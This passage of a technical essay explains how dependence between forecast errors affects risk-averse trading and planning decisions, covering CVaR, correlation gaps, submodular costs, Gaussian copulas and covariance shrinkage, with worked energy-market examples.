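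### Variance or CVaR as the objective

There are two common ways to put risk aversion into an optimisation. If the trader buys and sells a volume $V$, with expected profit $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ per unit, they are

$$mV-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sigma^2V^2 \quad\text{(mean-variance)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad (m-k\sigma)V \quad\text{(CVaR, normal profits)}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ measures risk aversion. The share of cases in the tail determines the constant $k$. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives $k$ as the standard normal density at the quantile where the tail begins, divided by the tail share. For the worst 5% of cases, $k$ is 2.06.

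With normal errors, dependence affects both objectives only through $\sigma$, and a smaller $\sigma$ is better under both at the same expected profit. Under the CVaR objective, the trader takes as much as possible or nothing, whereas under mean-variance the best volume is $m/(\lambda\sigma^2)$, so a wrong correlation changes the size of the trade. With $\lambda=0.005$, the trader in the example would buy 7.5 megawatt-hours when assuming independence and 37.5 when using the true correlation. With a 10 megawatt-hour battery, assuming independence would leave a quarter of the capacity idle, which is a milder error than rejecting the trade.

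The two objectives can give very different results when profits are not normally distributed. Suppose one trade earns 40 euros on 95% of days and loses 160 on the rest, while another earns 20 euros on 95% of days and 220 on the rest. Both have a mean of 30 euros and a standard deviation of 43.6, so they score the same under mean-variance. But the average profit over the worst 5% of days is −160 euros for the first and 20 euros for the second. Electricity prices spike, so this difference matters in practice.

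Fat tails also change $k$. Under Norton and colleagues' formula for a Student-t distribution, with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, $k$ rises only from 2.06 to 2.24 for the worst 5% of cases, but from 2.67 to 4.04 for the worst 1%. The assumed shape of the distribution therefore matters much more to a trader who measures risk by the worst 1% of cases than to one who uses the worst 5%.

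In *Risk-aware stochastic scheduling of multi-market energy storage systems*, Patrón, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prefer CVaR because storage operators care more about tail losses than about spread in both directions. They impose it as a limit rather than as a weighted term in the objective, so an operator can state the acceptable loss directly. Hirsch and Ziel point out that CVaR also has a computational advantage, because it fits into a mixed-integer linear programme, the usual form for a battery with yes-or-no choices, and variance does not.

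### How risk grows with the number of outcomes

With $n$ outcomes, the variance of a weighted total is

$$\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}a_ia_j\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j.$$

The first sum has $n$ terms and the second has $n(n-1)/2$. A 24-hour day therefore has 24 variances and 276 covariances, so even modest correlations can add more to the total variance than the variances from the marginal forecasts do.

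If all $n$ errors have the same standard deviation and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the standard deviation of their sum is $\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}$ times what it would be under independence. For positive $r$, this factor grows without limit as $n$ increases. But errors that are far apart in time are usually less correlated than neighbouring ones. If the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring hours, $0.8^2$ between hours two apart, and so on, the factor levels off at $\sqrt{(1+0.8)/(1-0.8)}=3$.

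| Number of outcomes | Factor when every pair has correlation 0.3 | Factor when correlation starts at 0.8 and fades with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| 24 | 2.81 | 2.71 |
| 96 | 5.43 | 2.93 |
| Limit | None | 3 |

The 96 outcomes in the last column are the hours of four days. Splitting a single day into 96 quarter-hours gives a different factor, because neighbouring quarter-hours are closer together and more strongly correlated. If errors an hour apart still have a correlation of 0.8, the factor for the day is 5.40. The true risk of the daily total barely changes when the market switches to shorter periods, but someone who assumes independence now treats the total as the sum of four times as many independent errors. The move to quarter-hourly trading therefore makes that assumption worse for anyone who buys or sells all day.

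A battery owner buys as much as they sell, and this changes the calculation. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$ and the purchases and sales balance, the factor is $\sqrt{1-r}$ for any number of hours. With fading correlation the result depends on the battery's duration. Take a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours. A one-hour battery that buys and sells 16 hours apart has a true standard deviation 10% below the independent figure. A four-hour battery that buys in four consecutive hours and sells in the same four hours shifted by 16 has one 67% above it, because errors within each block add up and hardly cancel between the blocks. An owner who assumes independence is therefore slightly too cautious with the first battery and far too bold with the second. (In Hirsch and Ziel's measured results, too, dependence matters more for larger batteries and more risk-averse owners.)

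### Guarantees that must hold together

Some decisions involve a promise about every period at once. Suppose a supplier gives a 95% guarantee for each of 24 hours. The chance that all of them hold is 29% if the errors are independent and 95% if they move in perfect step. With normal errors and one-sided limits, it is 52% if every pair has a correlation of 0.3 and 80% at 0.8. This chance never falls when the correlations of normal errors rise, a result known as Slepian's theorem, which Yin derives from the result on supermodular functions. Assuming independence is therefore safe here if no correlation is negative, but it may be expensive because the supplier will hold more in reserve than necessary.

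It is unsafe to treat positively correlated errors as independent when guaranteeing a total. Suppose a grid operator buys reserves from eight equally uncertain providers and wants 99% confidence that the total is sufficient. If the operator assumes independence but every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the total will fall short 9% of the time instead of 1%. *Polynomial Chaos with Dependent Random Variables for Ancillary Services Procurement* (Ramseyer, Jacobs and Paolone, 2026) optimises such purchases for two zones with eight bids, using a Gaussian copula. With normal marginals, its solution meets the 99% requirements tightly in simulations of the dependent bids, but not in simulations that treat the same bids as independent.

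The wording of a guarantee can determine how much dependence matters. The Danish grid operator, Energinet, lets providers with uncertain capacity, such as fleets of charging electric cars, sell reserves if the full amount is available with a probability of at least 90%. Gade, Bindner and Kazempour (2024), in *Leveraging P90 Requirement*, model this as a single constraint over all 1,440 minutes of a day. If shortfalls last whole hours and are independent between hours, each hour must be 99.6% reliable to meet the constraint, whereas 90% is enough if every shortfall lasts the whole day. To guard against errors in estimating such a large joint distribution, Gade and colleagues require the constraint to hold for every distribution within a chosen distance of their samples.

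*Bidding in Ancillary Service Markets* (2024) treats the same rule as a limit on how often a provider can fall short. Energinet excludes a provider that is short more than 10% of the time, with checks perhaps once a quarter. The expected share of time in shortfall depends only on the marginal distributions, but the chance of failing a check also depends on the dependence between hours. A provider that aims to be short 9% of the time has about a 5% chance of exceeding the limit in a quarter if its hours are independent, and a 30% chance if all the hours in a day fall short together.

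### More correlations and more scenarios

Modelling dependence matters more when more outcomes are linked, but the dependence is also harder to estimate. The number of pairwise correlations grows from 276 for 24 periods to 4,560 for 96, while a year of data still contains only 365 daily observations of each pair.

Optimising with these correlations causes a bigger problem than the individual errors in them, because an optimiser picks the combination of positions with the lowest estimated risk and so tends to pick one whose risk the data happen to understate. For a minimum-variance portfolio with no limits on positions, a standard large-sample result is that the true standard deviation is $1/(1-n/T)$ times the estimated one, where $n$ is the number of outcomes and $T$ is the number of observations. With a year of daily data, the true standard deviation is 7% higher than estimated for 24 outcomes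 and 36% higher for 96.

CVaR, also called Expected Shortfall, requires even more data because it uses only the worst cases. *Contour map of estimation error for Expected Shortfall* (Kondor, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) calculates that an investor minimising the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases needs about 40 observations per asset to keep the error in the portfolio weights near 10%. For 100 assets, that is 16 years of daily returns. *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015), a fuller treatment, finds that the necessary samples are unrealistically large for any reasonable number of assets and confidence level.

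By the same ratio, 24 prices would need 960 days and 96 prices would need 3,840 days. These figures are only a rough guide for a battery, since they assume independent, identically distributed normal returns and no limits on positions, whereas a battery's charge limits prevent the most extreme mistakes.

If the investor assumes a normal distribution and estimates only its parameters, about two observations per asset suffice. Kondor and colleagues call this a dangerous illusion, because real market losses have fat tails, which the investor would still have to estimate from rare events. Their objection is strongest for an investor who looks at the worst 1% or 2.5% of cases, and weaker for a less risk-averse one, for whom the covariance matrix accounts for most of the risk. A later section covers several ways to stabilise a noisy covariance matrix.

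Once the joint distribution is in place, a forecaster can simulate as many scenarios as necessary, but the optimiser can handle only a limited number. The optimiser treats simulated scenarios like past data, so the ratio of 40 to 1 roughly applies to them too. In the wind farm problem, which covers a single hour, Shen and Ilic report a median solution time of 6.8 seconds with 50 scenarios and 720 seconds with 500. Their programme contains many yes-or-no variables, and a linear programme for a fixed schedule would slow down much less as scenarios are added.

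### One day or a whole year

A firm that trades every day may have little reason to worry about any single day. The table shows the purchase at 50 and sale at 80 repeated over several days, assuming that each day's result is independent of the others.

| Horizon | Expected profit | Worst-5% average, assuming independent hours | True worst-5% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30 | −28 | 4 |
| 4 days | 120 | 3 | 68 |
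| 365 days | 10,950 | 9,840 | 10,450 |

Expected profit grows with the number of days, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A trader who required a positive CVaR over four days instead of one would therefore accept the trade even with the wrong correlation. Over a year, the correlation between the two hours hardly matters to this decision. A trader who rejected the trade each morning because of the daily CVaR would give up almost 11,000 euros per megawatt-hour.

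The closest evidence from a market comes from Shen and Ilic, who simulate the wind farm's offers in New York for October 2019 and measure how far each day's profit falls below the best possible in hindsight. More risk aversion made this shortfall vary less from day to day but had no clear effect on its total. A simple rule of offering a fixed percentile of the wind forecast at a price of zero made the shortfall both smaller in total and less variable, so we can learn little from this month about what a good risk-averse strategy would cost.

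Averaging over days does not remove an error that persists from day to day. Suppose the expected gap of 30 euros is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 15 euros, and the same error applies to every day of the year. The worst-5% average is then about −1 euro a day, even over 365 days. Using the wrong correlation between the two hours would change it by only 0.1 euros. For annual risk, the firm should therefore look first at dependence between days and at lasting errors in its forecasting model.

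Caution about a single day still makes sense if one bad day can do lasting harm. A small firm may run out of cash for collateral, or a trader may hit a loss limit and have to stop. Debt can create similar pressure over longer periods, and Patrón and colleagues mention the need to recover project finance costs as a motive for limiting risk. In their two case studies, a hydrogen plant and a battery, tighter limits reduced the expected reward by up to about 500,000 dollars and improved results in the tail by up to about 1.5 million dollars. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what a shortfall would cost the firm. The risk limit should cover the period over which a shortfall matters, such as a day for a daily collateral call or a quarter for a loan if the bank checks the cash balance quarterly.

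## How much can be lost by assuming independence

A firm that has just entered a market may have good marginal forecasts but too few past errors to estimate how the errors move together. It can still work out the most it could lose by assuming independence. The theory for this covers events that either happen or don't, such as an order arriving or a machine failing, and assumes that the firm knows the probability of each event but nothing about the dependence between them.

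### The correlation gap and the price of correlations

In 1958 Herbert Scarf proposed a cautious approach to this problem: choose the decision with the lowest expected cost under the worst joint distribution that fits the marginals. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, compare this robust approach with simply assuming independence. Let $f(x,S)$ be the cost of decision $x$ when the set of events $S$ occurs, let $\mathbb{E}_I$ be the expectation under independence, and let $g(x)$ be the highest expected cost of $x$ under any joint distribution with the given marginals. The *correlation gap* of a decision is

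$$\kappa(x)=\frac{g(x)}{\mathbb{E}_I[f(x,S)]}.$$

The *correlation gap* measures how far assuming independence can understate the expected cost of a fixed decision. *Price of Correlations in Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2012) defines the *price of correlations*, which compares two decisions by their worst-case expected cost $g$. It equals $g(x_I)/g(x_R)$, where $x_I$ is the best decision under independence and $x_R$ is the robust decision, which minimizes $g$.

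The gap can be large while the price is 1, because the firm may choose the same plan either way. But the price can never exceed the gap at $x_I$. If that gap is at most $k$, then

$$g(x_I)\le k\,\mathbb{E}_I[f(x_I,S)]\le k\,\mathbb{E}_I[f(x_R,S)]\le k\,g(x_R).$$

The middle step holds because $x_I$ is the best choice under independence. The last step holds because the worst case is taken over a set of joint distributions that includes the independent one.

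### Costs that share a resource

Suppose a workshop has four machines, A to D, and pays 1 for each machine it starts that day. Five customers may place orders:

| Order | Machines it needs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 30% |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 35% |
| 3 | C, D | 30% |
| 4 | A, C | 35% |
| 5 | B, D | 35% |

Order 4 costs 2 on its own, 1 if order 1 has already started machine A, and nothing if order 2 has started all four. A cost is *submodular* if the marginal cost of an event never rises when other events have also occurred:

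$$f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\le f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T)\quad\text{whenever } T\subseteq S \text{ and } i\notin S.$$

If the orders are independent, each machine stays off with probability 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 30%, and the expected cost is 2.82. In the worst case, orders 1 and 3 arrive together on 30% of days, order 2 arrives alone on 35%, and orders 4 and 5 arrive together on the remaining 35%. All four machines then start every day, so the cost is 4 and the correlation gap is 1.42. (The numbers come from an abstract example by Ramachandra and Natarajan (2026), in *Counterexample to a conjecture on the pairwise independent correlation gap using AI*.)

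Agrawal and colleagues show that, for any number of events with any probabilities, the gap is at most $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, if the cost is submodular and never falls when another event occurs. The same limit applies to the price of correlations, provided the cost meets these conditions under every decision the firm could take. For a given number of events $n$, the limit is lower, at $1/(1-(1-1/n)^n)$, which is 1.33 for two events, 1.49 for five and 1.56 for 24.

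Costs reach the bound when there are $n$ events, each with probability $1/n$, and a cost of 1 is incurred if any of them occurs. Suppose a landlord has 24 lifts, each of which breaks down on one day in 24, and a repair company charges 1,000 euros for a visit however many lifts it fixes. If breakdowns are independent, the chance of a visit on a given day is $1-(23/24)^{24}$, or 64%, and the expected cost is 640 euros a day. In the worst case, breakdowns never coincide, so exactly one lift fails each day and the landlord pays 1,000 euros daily.

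Suppose the company also offers a contract at 650 euros a day. A landlord who assumes independence declines it, while a robust landlord accepts it. The price of correlations is 1,000/650, or about 1.54.

The worst case for a submodular cost involves negative dependence. If the lifts all failed on the same day, one visit would fix them all, and the average cost would be only 42 euros a day. More generally, Yin's result on supermodular functions implies that assuming independence never understates a submodular cost when the true dependence is a Gaussian copula with no negative correlations. Forecast errors for neighbouring periods are usually positively correlated, so losses near the bound should be rare when forecasting such periods.

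Overstating the cost can also be expensive. If the contract costs 600 euros a day, the landlord who assumes independence accepts it, and pays 14 times too much if the lifts fail together. The price of correlations is still 1, because the robust landlord accepts the contract too. The bound of 1.58 limits only the loss relative to a robust decision, so the loss relative to the decision of someone who knows the dependence can be much larger.

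### Costs of simultaneous failure

The supermodular costs of the previous section are the opposite case, because the marginal cost of an event never falls when other events have also occurred. Suppose a town loses power, at a cost of 1, only when all $n$ of its wind farms have no wind, and each farm has no wind half the time. The expected cost is $2^{-n}$ if the farms are independent and 1/2 if the wind always drops at all of them together. The correlation gap is therefore $2^{n-1}$, which is 2 for two wind farms, 512 for ten and 8.4 million for 24.

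Assuming independence can understate the chance of joint failure by a larger factor when individual failures are rarer. If each of three backup generators fails 1% of the time, the chance that all three fail is one in a million under independence and one in a hundred if they always fail together.

Agrawal and colleagues turn this into a decision about buying capacity in advance. Each of ten customers needs one unit with probability 1/2. The supplier can buy up to nine units in advance for 1 each, or all ten for 12, and pays 1,024 for each unit it has to add later. If demands are independent, all ten customers need a unit only once in 1,024 cases, so buying nine has an expected cost of 10 and looks better than buying ten for 12. But if either all the customers need a unit or none do, buying nine has an expected cost of 521, while buying ten still costs 12. The ratio of these two costs, which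 is the price of correlations, is about 43.

For a supermodular cost, the worst joint distribution is the one in which each event occurs only when all the more likely ones do. With three events of probability 50%, 30% and 10%, nothing happens 50% of the time, only the first event occurs 20% of the time, only the first two occur 20% of the time, and all three occur 10% of the time. For $n$ events, the robust problem therefore needs only $n+1$ scenarios.

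The same idea works for prices or demand. A forecaster can sort every column of scenarios from low to high, so that all outcomes rise together, and compare the plan's expected cost with its expected cost under independent scenarios. If the cost is supermodular, the difference is the most that dependence can add. The firm can keep assuming independence when the difference is small, but Agrawal, in *Optimization under Uncertainty*, recommends investing in data on the correlations when it is large.

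For submodular costs, finding the worst joint distribution is NP-hard in general, as Ramachandra (2026) notes in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*. A general limit such as 1.58 is therefore more useful for these costs.

### Exceptions to the rule

As a rough rule, the loss from assuming independence is limited when forecasts concern demands on a shared resource, but can be very large when simultaneous failures cause damage. Sharing a resource does not always keep the loss small, however. In an example adapted from Agrawal and colleagues, a delivery firm has 100 customers, ten in each of ten districts. Each van can serve one customer per district, so the firm needs as many vans as there are orders in the busiest district. Each customer has a 10% chance of ordering on a given day. If orders are independent, the firm needs 2.6 vans on average. If instead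 everyone in one randomly chosen district orders each day and nobody else does, it needs ten.

The gap is 3.8 and grows with the number of customers. The marginal cost doesn't fall steadily here. The first order of the day needs a van, and a second order from another district needs no extra van, but an order does need an extra van if someone else in its district has also ordered.

For some other problems, the limit on the loss lies in between. For a firm that decides where to open facilities before it knows which customers will need them, Agrawal and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of customers.

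The bound also fails if an event can lower the cost. Suppose the mains supply fails with probability 1%, a backup generator is ready with probability 99%, and a hospital loses 1 if the mains fail while the generator isn't ready. This cost is submodular, but its expected value is 0.0001 under independence and 0.01 in the worst case, a gap of 100. *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016) uses a cost of this form to show that the gap has no general limit. *On Submodular Prophet Inequalities and Correlation Gap* (2021) gives a weaker bound of $1.58/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely event. This is 158 for the hospital. The problem is easier to see if the second event is described as "the generator is not ready", because the hospital then loses only when both events happen.

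A planner could instead assume only that each pair of events is independent, and prepare for the worst joint distribution that fits. In the workshop example, this raises the expected cost from 2.82 to at most 2.99, still far below the true worst case of 4. Ramachandra and Natarajan had conjectured that the true worst case is never more than 4/3 times the pairwise one. The workshop example, which they found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, disproves this, since its ratio is at least 1.336. Ramachandra then proved that 4/3 is the limit for four events, and that the ratio can approach 1.58 as the number of events grows, the same as for full independence.

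If a planner tested the pairs and found them independent, the workshop's worst possible cost would be about a quarter lower.

### Expected costs, risk and profits

All these bounds concern expected cost. For a risk-averse decision-maker, assuming independence can be dangerous even when it doesn't affect expected cost. Suppose an insurer has ten policies, each with a 10% chance of a claim of 1. The expected total is 1 whatever the dependence, so the correlation gap is 1. But if the insurer holds a reserve of 3, the expected shortfall is 0.0146 if claims are independent and 0.7 if either all ten policies claim or none do. The second figure is 48 times the first because a shortfall beyond a reserve is a supermodular cost.

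The bounds also require that the cost is never negative. A battery owner's trading profit can be positive or negative, so a ratio of expected profits may be meaningless. Even where the bound applies, it only guarantees a worst-case cost at most 58% higher than the robust decision's, which is little use to a firm with a margin of 5%.

The worst case also doesn't predict a typical loss. The landlord would reach the worst case only if no two lifts ever failed on the same day. A firm with enough past data can measure the loss directly, using the methods in a later section.

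### Predicting expected values before optimising

A common approach in machine learning is to train a model to predict expected values, then optimise as if those predictions were certain. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) compares this with *end-to-end* training, which adjusts the model to minimise the loss from the resulting decisions. It shows that predicting first can lead to poor decisions even with unlimited data and perfect predictions of the expected values.

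The problem arises when the cost is the product of two uncertain quantities, because separate predictions omit their covariance, as independent scenarios did for the gas company. Cameron and colleagues prove their result with an extreme case. Suppose a planner assigns ten jobs to one of two routes, and each job costs the number of units times the cost per unit. On route 1, one of these numbers is 20 and the other is 0, with either equally likely to be the 20, so the cost is always zero. On route 2, both are always 9, so each job costs 81. Both numbers have an expected value of 10 on route 1, and multiplying these gives a predicted cost of 100 per job. The planner therefore picks route 2 and pays 810, when route 1 would have cost nothing. If both plans also have a fixed cost, the ratio of route 2's total cost to route 1's grows without limit as the planner adds jobs.

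Cameron and colleagues define the price of correlations differently from Agrawal and colleagues. They compare the decision made by assuming independence with the best decision under the true distribution. By that definition, the price of correlations for the landlord's 600-euro contract is 14 if the lifts fail together, so 1.58 is not an upper limit even for submodular costs.

They also simulate a delivery company that has to choose one of 20 sites to serve 20 customers. The aim is to minimise travel time weighted by demand, and at half the sites travel time is correlated with demand. End-to-end training matched the best available decision at every correlation. Predicting the averages separately did much worse when the correlation was strongly positive, but negative correlation changed the gap little. (The distribution printed in the paper depends only on the square of the correlation, so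 it cannot have produced this asymmetry. The simulation presumably used a different one.)

Assuming independence can lead to the wrong choice when the correlation has one sign but not the other. Suppose two sites have average travel times of 5.5 and 6 minutes, and average demand is 10 deliveries. Multiplying the averages gives totals of 55 and 60 minutes, so the first site looks better. If demand and the first site's travel time both have a standard deviation of 3 and their correlation is 0.8, the covariance adds 7.2 minutes, which brings the first site's total to 62.2 minutes and makes it the worse choice. At a correlation of −0.8, the covariance subtracts 7.2 minutes, so the first site is still the right choice even though the estimate is off by the same amount.

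The company can avoid this mistake without end-to-end training by averaging the product of demand and travel time in past data, which is the benchmark that the neural network matched. Separate averages would also be enough if demand and travel time were independent given everything the forecaster observes. For example, if rain is the only thing that links them, the forecaster can predict each from the weather and multiply the predictions. Cameron and colleagues found several published applications, including bus planning, ride-sharing and car supply chains, that multiply separate predictions without such an adjustment. They had no access to the raw data, so they could not measure the resulting loss.

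End-to-end training can also fail if the model's output cannot represent dependence. Cameron and colleagues give an example with two events that always occur together or not at all. The best plan costs 1 in either case but would be ruinous if only one event occurred. A model that outputs only a separate probability for each event can never lead the optimiser to this plan, because any probabilities that allow both events or neither to occur also allow just one to occur. With a joint forecast containing the two real scenarios, the optimiser would find the plan.

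*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) shows that, with enough data, estimating a full distribution before optimising beats end-to-end training if the assumed family of distributions contains the true one, and does worse otherwise. A forecaster who models dependence first therefore needs a family that fits the errors reasonably well.

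## Building a joint forecast with Gaussian methods

The simplest way to build a joint forecast is to assume the errors follow a multivariate normal distribution. The forecaster then needs only the standard deviation of each error and the correlation between each pair of errors. A Gaussian copula uses correlations in the same way, but each marginal forecast keeps its own distribution.

### Normal errors around a point forecast

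Suppose a trader has point forecasts of 80, 100 and 128 euros for hours 17, 18 and 19, and a record of past forecasts for the same hours. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each past day, subtract the forecasts from the prices. The forecasts must be the ones the trader had when bidding, from a model that had not yet seen that day's prices.
2. Check that the errors average about zero in each hour, then calculate their standard deviations and correlations.
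3. Draw a set of correlated standard normal numbers, one for each hour.
4. Multiply each number by the standard deviation for its hour and add the result to tomorrow's point forecast. This gives one scenario, and the trader repeats steps 3 and 4 for each further one.

Step 3 starts from independent draws, which any statistical software can supply. The trader factors the correlation matrix $R$ into $LL^\top$, where $L$ has only zeros above its diagonal (the *Cholesky factor*), and multiplies the independent draws by $L$. If the correlation is 0.6 between neighbouring hours and 0.36 between hours 17 and 19, then

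$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.6&0.8&0\\0.36&0.48&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Independent draws of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 become correlated draws of 0.5, 1.1 and 1.06. Multiplying these by the standard deviations of 10, 15 and 31.5 euros and adding the mean forecasts gives a scenario of 85.0, 116.5 and 161.4 euros.

A Gaussian joint forecast is good enough if the errors are roughly symmetric, their spread is stable and the forecast quantities are not near a bound. It is also good enough for a trader on a fixed schedule who cares only about the mean and variance of profit, because the covariance matrix determines that variance whatever the shape of the error distribution.

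If a marginal forecast is skewed, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gets its tails wrong. Suppose the marginal forecast for hour 19 is $80+40e^{0.6z}$, where $z$ is standard normal. This distribution also has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 31.5, but it has a long upper tail and never goes below 80. The normal distribution gives a 6% chance of a price below 80. It also gives 201 euros as the price with a 1% chance of being exceeded, compared with 242 under the marginal forecast. Normal errors can also violate physical bounds. Near sunset, they would give many scenarios in which a solar farm produces negative power.

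Changes in variance are harder to notice. Suppose that on 90% of days the errors in two hours have a correlation of 0.8, and that on the other 10% their standard deviations are five times as large and their correlation is only 0.2. The raw errors then have a correlation of 0.36, because the few days with large errors account for most of the variance. Dividing each error by the standard deviation expected for its day raises the correlation to 0.74. Grothe and colleagues make this kind of adjustment with a time series model fitted to 364 days of errors. They then estimate the dependence from the latest 90 standardised errors.

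### The Gaussian copula, step by step

Zhang, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2024), in *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems*, set out the full procedure for forecasts of demand, wind and solar power:

1. Collect past marginal forecasts $F_i$ and the outcomes $y_i$ that followed.
2. Turn each outcome into its probability level $u_i=F_i(y_i)$, the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred. This is the *probability integral transform*.
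3. Turn each level into a *normal score* $z_i=\Phi^{-1}(u_i)$.
4. Estimate the correlation matrix $R$ of the scores.
5. Draw correlated standard normal numbers $v_i$ using $R$.
6. Turn each draw into an outcome with tomorrow's marginal forecast, $\hat y_i=F_i^{-1}(\Phi(v_i))$.

If the marginal forecasts are calibrated, the levels in step 2 spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scores in step 3 are standard normal. The table shows steps 2 and 3 for one past day.

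| | Hour 17 | Hour 18 | Hour 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal forecast for that day | Normal, mean 75, s.d. 10 | Normal, mean 90, s.d. 15 | $80+40e^{0.6z}$ |
| Price | 82 | 99 | 160 |
| Probability level | 0.758 | 0.726 | 0.876 |
| Normal score | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.16 |

With a normal marginal, the score is the error divided by its standard deviation. For hour 19, that would give 1.02 instead of 1.16.

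Suppose the scores over all past days have the same correlations as before. The same independent draws then give this scenario for tomorrow:

| | Hour 17 | Hour 18 | Hour 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draw | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correlated draw | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Probability level | 0.691 | 0.864 | 0.855 |
| Marginal forecast for tomorrow | Normal, mean 80, s.d. 10 | Normal, mean 100, s.d. 15 | $80+40e^{0.6z}$ |
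| Price in the scenario | 85.0 | 116.5 | 155.6 |

The correlations do not alter the marginals. In the last row of $L$, the squares $0.36^2+0.48^2+0.8^2$ add up to 1, so the correlated draw for hour 19 is still standard normal. The price in hour 19 exceeds 187 euros exactly when this draw exceeds 1.645, which happens 5% of the time whatever the other two hours do. In general,

$$P(\hat y_i\le p)=P\big(v_i\le\Phi^{-1}(F_i(p))\big)=F_i(p).$$

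With only a few scenarios, the simulated marginal distributions will still differ slightly from the forecasts by chance, unless the forecaster fixes each variable's values in advance and uses the simulated ranks only to reorder them.

The entries of $R$ are correlations between normal scores. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the final values generally have different correlations. In the example, a correlation of 0.60 between the scores for hours 18 and 19 becomes 0.55 between the prices.

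### Marginals with gaps or spikes

Steps 2 and 6 need a complete distribution, but many forecasting models supply only a few quantiles, such as the 10%, 20% and so on up to the 90%. Choi and colleagues draw straight lines between these quantiles and extend the tails with a formula. For levels $u$ below 10%, it is

$$Q(u)=q_{0.1}-(q_{0.2}-q_{0.1})\log_2\frac{0.1}{u}.$$

Each halving of the probability moves the quantile by the same distance. If the 10% quantile is 60 euros and the 20% quantile is 66, the 5% quantile is 54 and the 2.5% quantile is 48. The average over the worst 5% of days can depend heavily on this formula, since the model forecasts no quantiles below 10%.

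If a forecast distribution has a spike, an outcome at the spike has no single probability level. Hirsch and Ziel (2023), in *Multivariate Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets*, model price changes over 15 minutes, many of which are exactly zero because nobody traded. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of a fall and a 40% chance of no change, the probability level jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 at zero. In this case, they would give an unchanged price a random level between 0.3 and 0.7.

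### Correlation matrices from little data

With 90 days of data, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true value is zero. Even if all 24 hourly errors were independent, the largest of the 276 estimated correlations would typically be around 0.3 in size. When there are more outcomes than observations, the estimated correlation matrix is singular, so some combination of positions appears to carry no risk. This happens with 96 quarter-hours and a 90-day window. It also happens in the largest case in Zhang and colleagues, which has 10,848 outcomes and almost 59 million correlations, because the year of hourly data before the first test month can supply at most 8,760 forecast windows, most of them overlapping.

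The forecaster can steady the estimates by shrinking them or by imposing a pattern with fewer parameters:

| Structure | Correlation between outcomes $i$ and $j$ | Number of parameters | For 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | $r_{ij}$ | $n(n-1)/2$ | 276 |
| Shrinkage towards independence | $(1-\lambda)\,r_{ij}$ | $n(n-1)/2+1$ | 277 |
| Equal correlation | $c$ | 1 | 1 |
| Decay | $r^{\lvert i-j\rvert}$ | 1 | 1 |
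| $k$ common factors | $\sum_{m=1}^{k}v_{im}v_{jm}$ | $nk-k(k-1)/2$ | 24 with one factor, 47 with two |
| Kronecker product, $D$ series over $H$ periods | Correlation between series × correlation between periods | $D(D-1)/2+H(H-1)/2$ | 286 for five series |

**Shrinkage.** A forecaster who shrinks the matrix replaces $\hat R$ by $(1-\lambda)\hat R+\lambda R_0$, where $R_0$ is a simpler target. If the target is independence, every correlation shrinks by the share $\lambda$. *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (2024) uses a rule by Schäfer and Strimmer that compares the noise in the estimates with their size:

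$$\lambda=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_{i\ne j}\widehat{\mathrm{var}}(\hat r_{ij})}{\sum_{i\ne j}\hat r_{ij}^2}\right).$$

Suppose ten days of data for three hours give correlations of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. With the usual approximation $(1-r^2)^2/(T-1)$ for $T$ days, the sampling variances of these estimates are 0.029, 0.063 and 0.109, which add up to 0.200. The squared correlations add up to 0.75, so $\lambda = 0.200/0.75 = 0.27$. Multiplying the correlations by $1-\lambda$ shrinks them to 0.51, 0.37 and 0.07. If the same estimates came from 90 days, $\lambda$ would be 0.03.

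Any positive $\lambda$ makes a singular matrix invertible, but *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) notes that shrinkage also introduces bias. If every pair of 24 errors has a true correlation of 0.3, shrinking the correlations by 27% towards zero understates the standard deviation of the total by 12%. Shrinking towards the average correlation avoids this bias for an equally weighted total of standardised errors, because it leaves the sum of the correlations unchanged.

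*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) shrinks the error covariance matrix towards a factor model for a similar reason, to preserve the errors that many series share. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) reports that methods using two shrinkage targets at once bring limited improvements or take much more computing.

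**Decay.** For outcomes in time order, the simplest pattern sets the correlation between outcomes $i$ and $j$ to $r^{|i-j|}$. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern, and *Multi-Period Flexibility Forecast for Low Voltage Prosumers* (2017) writes it as $e^{-|i-j|/\nu}$ for solar power. The matrix in the worked example has this form with $r=0.6$. Sampling is easy because each draw is $r$ times the previous one plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a new independent draw.

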